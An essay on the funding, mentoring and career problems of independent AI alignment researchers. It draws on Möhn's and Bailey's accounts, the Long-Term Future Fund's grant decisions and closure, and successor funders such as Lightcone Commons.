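*I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020) describes Richard Möhn's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher, mostly without funding. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without a grant. The LTFF and another fund then turned him down. A research camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself while it ran.

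He needed results and contacts to get funding, but he needed funding to have time to produce results and to travel to meet people. Living near other researchers would have helped, but he didn't want to move his family.

Other people describe similar problems on a smaller scale. The researcher with the two-month trial wanted to continue, didn't get the next grant, and signed up to deliver food while waiting for other replies. A grant can be worth less than a salary of the same size because the researcher may have to pay for healthcare and a pension. Shimi explains that being self-employed in France makes it harder to rent a flat or get a loan, so he receives his funding through a nonprofit that gives him a proper contract. Wentworth left his job as a data scientist about a year before his first grant, though he thinks someone with his background who knew what they wanted could be ready in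 a few months. Duleba was waiting to hear about a grant when she wrote.

Möhn also had to use his money to pay for study. He knew more than most young alignment researchers about building software, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research. Rodriguez told Long that she had also felt she should know more maths, but she still produced a useful model. Möhn's gaps were real, and months of self-study didn't close them. A friend who tells you to ignore your self-doubt and send a draft may be right that you should send it, even if the doubt is justified.

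Jay Bailey, a software engineer, found another way round the problem. In 2023 he spent a lot of time on mathematics at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. He later struggled to keep up with a teammate in a two-week research sprint and gave up on it. He had already accepted six months' funding for a project in the same area with a stronger researcher, Joseph Bloom. Bailey ended up doing the engineering tasks that Bloom hadn't got round to.

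Bailey explains this with a hypothetical example in which Bloom does research five times as fast as Bailey and engineering twice as fast. An hour of engineering from Bailey saves Bloom half an hour, in which Bloom can do as much research as Bailey would in two and a half hours. So Bailey contributes more by doing engineering, even though Bloom is better at both. Someone working entirely alone can't divide the work this way, so they also have to do the things they are bad at.

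Independent researchers also risk spending months on a result that someone else publishes first. The developer with the 453-hour project warns that a team at Google or OpenAI can make a small group's work outdated within weeks, and suggests picking small questions from the ends of recent papers, though other readers of those papers may pick the same ones. In the comments on *So you want to contribute to AI governance research*, a researcher says they dropped a project because another paper had already covered it, but they had only done preparatory work, so they probably lost little. Neither Rodriguez nor Long discusses this risk, but it makes Long's habit of holding on to work much riskier.

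A structured programme would help with several of these problems, but getting into one has become hard. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme's admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

### Who writes these accounts

People who choose to write about their year of independent research differ from those who don't. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* describes roughly a dozen people who took the same introductory course in AI safety. Very few have published peer-reviewed technical work since. Many applied to competitive fellowships such as MATS, and none got in. They say they gave up because they lacked mentorship, and we only know about them because a friend who did publish mentioned them in a footnote. Bailey wrote up his mistakes partly because the research people notice tends to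 be impressive, which gives newcomers a skewed idea of what an average researcher produces.

Some of the researchers whose stories ended more happily also took jobs. Bailey went to work for the British government's AI taskforce, and the researcher who let the September deadline pass joined an institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither can know whether they would have got there sooner by applying for jobs from the start. Altair wonders whether working without colleagues is a huge mistake, but however honest he is about 2022, he can't know what the year would have been like with colleagues.

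Researchers' explanations of what went wrong can also change. Two weeks after announcing his departure, Möhn added that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been trying to produce results before learning the basics of machine learning. By December 2020, he thought that going straight to projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area, perhaps the programming theory that already interested him.

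The outcomes people report also depend on when they write. Byrnes would have had a discouraging story just after the LTFF rejected him. Someone who replied to *I'm leaving AI alignment* had once mostly given up on contributing to the field, but had kept reading about it for years. Möhn himself left to do work he found fun, after four years of doing what he thought he should. His later profile links him to Ashgro, which sponsors other people's projects.

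## Grantmakers on who should be paid to work alone

The Long-Term Future Fund turned down both Byrnes and Möhn, but one of its managers could think of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers. When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. Most of its managers had full-time jobs elsewhere, many in the fields they funded, and spent a few hours a week assessing applications. They all approved grants to people working alone but disagreed about how long anyone should work that way.

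### A disagreement inside the fund

Adam Gleave, then one of the managers, thought it was hard to do great work independently. He thought an organisation's structure and mentorship were huge advantages. He was open to funding independent work over the long term, but he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant.

Gleave was much keener on short grants, and saw a spell of independence mainly as a way into a job. Employers are cautious about hiring because firing people is bad for morale and a probation period takes a lot of supervision, so someone who might be either brilliant or hopeless often doesn't get the job. A grant gives that person time to produce work that an employer can look at.

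A commenter objected that there weren't enough jobs, and that even entry-level posts in AI safety were so competitive that you couldn't tell much from a rejection about whether the applicant would have been good at the job. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021, agreed, and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely accepted the point about jobs. He had seen extremely talented people rejected from AI PhD programmes that he was sure would have admitted them a few years earlier. But he wanted to respond by helping organisations grow faster, and was hesitant about a large fraction of the field working alone for years.

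The commenter also pointed out that the founders of existing AI safety organisations had no mentors in the field, and that independent researchers now have more support than the founders did. This shows that some people can manage without a mentor, but not how many, because nobody has counted those who tried at the same time and failed. The founders also didn't stay alone for long. The commenter described an organisation as little more than a permanent collaboration between formerly independent researchers, which is quite close to Gleave's view. Gleave said the main thing that would make him more excited about long-term independent research was seeing flourishing communities form among independent researchers. Online forums helped, but he still thought independence was much worse than a job. The commenter replied that they and others were trying to build such communities.

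A third manager denied that the fund was sceptical of independent researchers. This manager expected many great things to come out of independent research, but thought it was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who could waste a lot of talent and have a bad time. Someone replied that graduate school was the bigger trap because it takes five to ten times as long, so the fund should be five to ten times as hesitant about paying for it. The manager was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school, but disputed the multiplier because many people quit a doctorate that doesn't suit them.

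The same critic suggested telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the rest of the money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times. Telling grantees this would help people who realise early that they dislike the work, but it would probably do less for someone like the researcher who let a September deadline slip and kept going.

### What convinced the fund

Wentworth also explained how to get paid for working independently in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He summarised the view of Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, that successful applicants usually had one of three things: an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a real strategy, which was rare; a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted; or work already published online that showed the same understanding. Wentworth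 expected most newcomers to need the published work. He guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly answer Hamming's questions got funded.

This means that withholding drafts hurts an independent researcher's chances of funding. Rodriguez still had her salary while she held hers back. A researcher without an employer who did the same would have had nothing to show the fund, and probably fewer people able to vouch for them.

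Reports on individual grants show how much the managers relied on indirect evidence. Habryka recommended $100,000 towards two years of Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment. He had engaged relatively little with its central ideas and hadn't found anyone who could explain them to him simply, so he relied on positive references and the understanding she showed in other discussions. He also recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's research, although he strongly disagreed with most of the directions Turner had taken. Turner had found more of interest in one approach than Habryka had expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed him to be partly wrong.

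That is an attractive way to fund people with unusual ideas, but it only works if the manager has noticed them. One former manager became sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision.

### Funding for a few months

By the time it closed, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years of work, so an average grant would cover one person for about five months. Many grants funded one-off projects or moves between research fields, and the managers didn't expect to renew most of them.

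The fund also held renewals to a higher standard. It was willing to back projects that would probably fail, in the hope that a few would do very well, but it didn't want to keep paying for projects that clearly weren't working. It did renew some people's grants, including that of Robert Miles, whom it first funded in April 2019. So a grant came with a deadline and much more at stake than the few hundred dollars Rodriguez paid Long. This was easier for people whose projects could show strong progress within months than for those whose ideas needed longer to make sense to anyone else.

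The fund later published a list of proposals it had narrowly accepted or rejected, changing the details to protect the applicants. It didn't reveal which ones it had funded.

| Borderline proposal | Duration | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue independent research on deception in language models | 6 months | $60,000 |
| Build a test of goal-directed behaviour in language models | 3 months, three people | $65,000 |
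| Doctoral research on predicting how AI systems behave | 3 years | $175,000 |
| Replace parts of a language model with readable programs | Weekends only | $6,000 |

The independent researcher at the top of the table already had papers at major machine learning venues and had grown a volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. Funding them would cost $10,000 a month, about twice as much as the doctoral student. If that was a borderline case, a newcomer with a good idea but no record was unlikely to get funding. But the fund could review the researcher's results after six months and decide not to continue, which partly answers the worry about traps.

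The standard for funding also changed for reasons unrelated to the applicants. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, much of the money for this kind of work disappeared. The fund raised its standards so much that it estimated it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 it also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the new standard. One person who had applied in April emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. Researchers who already doubt themselves may easily take a rejection, or silence, as a verdict on their work when the fund is short of money.

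### Judging the work as well as the date

The grantmakers' problem differs most from the one Rodriguez and Long discuss in that grantmakers have to judge whether the work is good and whether the question is worth studying. An accountability partner can insist that you send a draft on Friday without knowing either. Rodriguez helped Long finish his projects, but he didn't need her to decide whether AI consciousness was worth studying.

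Caleb Parikh, who later led the fund, recommended $10,840 in travel funding for a workshop Long was running on consciousness in current and near-term AI systems, which was meant to produce a report. Parikh thought that surprisingly few people worked on the subject and that Long was an excellent fit for it. A reader asked what the consciousness of present-day systems had to do with extinction or the long-term future. Someone from Open Philanthropy, giving a personal view, answered that people might waste enormous resources on systems that feel nothing or mistreat systems that do feel something, and that either mistake could be serious. Reasonable people can disagree about this, and giving Long a deadline wouldn't have settled it.

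Grantmakers have too little time to keep judging the work as it develops. In 2023 the fund had nine managers, who generally worked three to ten hours a week, and it received about 90 applications a month. That left roughly one to four hours for each application, even if the managers did nothing else. Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays outside evaluators to recommend grants, has also been short of time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, one of its evaluators describes a 2026 round with over 200 applications and a suggested 30 hours to consider them, or about nine minutes each. The evaluator spent longer than that, sometimes several times longer in past rounds, and still felt short of time.

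Braun, who complained about the field's incentives, had planned to list ambitious projects that hadn't worked out but deserved praise. He dropped the idea because he didn't feel comfortable choosing projects without analyzing each one more thoroughly, and he didn't think the analysis was worth the effort.

A mentor is an experienced researcher who judges the content of someone's work as well as whether it is on time, and so can do some of what both the friend and the funder do. Programmes such as MATS also let mentors narrow the question before the newcomer begins. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collects the projects that mentors offered at MATS and three similar programmes, and treats each as a bet on a research direction. A newcomer who joins one of these projects relies on the mentor's judgement, including any mistakes in it.

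That judgement can also help people get funding afterwards. Four researchers who had worked together at MATS asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $167,480 to continue a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Thomas Larsen, the fund manager who assessed the application, thought their ideas were reasonable but not amazing, and none of the four had an established research record. Strong references from Wentworth and Collin Burns, whose paper they were building on, made Larsen much more excited, and the fund gave them a grant.

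The best-known evidence that programmes work is their alumni's careers. MATS began as a side project by students, with five people in its first cohort. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

That is an impressive figure, but it's hard to say how much of it is due to the mentoring. The programme turns away more than nine in ten applicants, so the people it accepts probably had a good chance of getting such jobs anyway. Employers may also treat a place at MATS as a sign of quality, so alumni could benefit from having been selected even if they learned little. And having a job in the field doesn't show that someone has become better at choosing questions. It would be more useful to compare people who just got in with people who just missed out, based on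 the quality of their research a few years later.

There is even less evidence about the alternative, paying people to study by themselves. In 2023 a reader asked the Long-Term Future Fund how many recipients of its training grants were doing useful work several years later. The fund had no public data, but its own light checks suggested that the grants were often useful, and it hoped to publish a proper evaluation. Another reader, who also advised on grants, said the success rate would affect how readily they recommended independent research.

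### Who pays now

The fund announced its closure on 11 August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) writes that it closed partly because other funders now make many small grants in AI safety and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Grants to individuals were also among the most legally difficult for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, and Parikh found himself choosing which grants to consider based on what the Centre could comfortably handle.

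The managers kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which launched the same day. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, individuals can apply at any time, usually for $10,000 to $150,000. The initial gift would pay for between six and ninety grants of that size, so the fund will need to raise more.

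Unlike its predecessor, the new fund has full-time staff. EA Funds thinks the field has done a lot to train people and less to start the organisations that would employ them, so it especially wants to help new organisations get going. This is closer to Gleave's preferred answer to the shortage of jobs. An individual with a project is still eligible, but someone who hopes to work alone for years may find it harder to make their case.

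Much of the old fund's remaining money went into Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka set up so that several funders could share applications and costs. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Evaluators rank the projects they would fund, and funders choose which evaluators to follow. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second pays the remaining $50,000. Nobody can veto a grant and one enthusiastic backer is enough, which should suit researchers with unusual ideas.

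It doesn't remove the advantage of knowing the right people. A reader of Parikh's announcement pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. Location matters too. A reader in India told Habryka that independent research was already difficult there, and suggested paying people under a contract for services to avoid the rules on foreign donations. Habryka said he'd look into it, but Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* still warned in November that grants to India and Russia were nearly impossible.

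By then the platform had decided its first round and was accepting new applications, including from individuals. If their work counts as charitable, it offers them fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity receives and manages the money for them. People who applied after the August deadline should hear by about 23 January 2027. Habryka wants some backers to be able to make smaller grants within a week or two.

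More money may be coming, since many employees of AI companies plan to give away some of their new wealth. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that the field's largest existing donors also have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could shrink several sources of grants at once.
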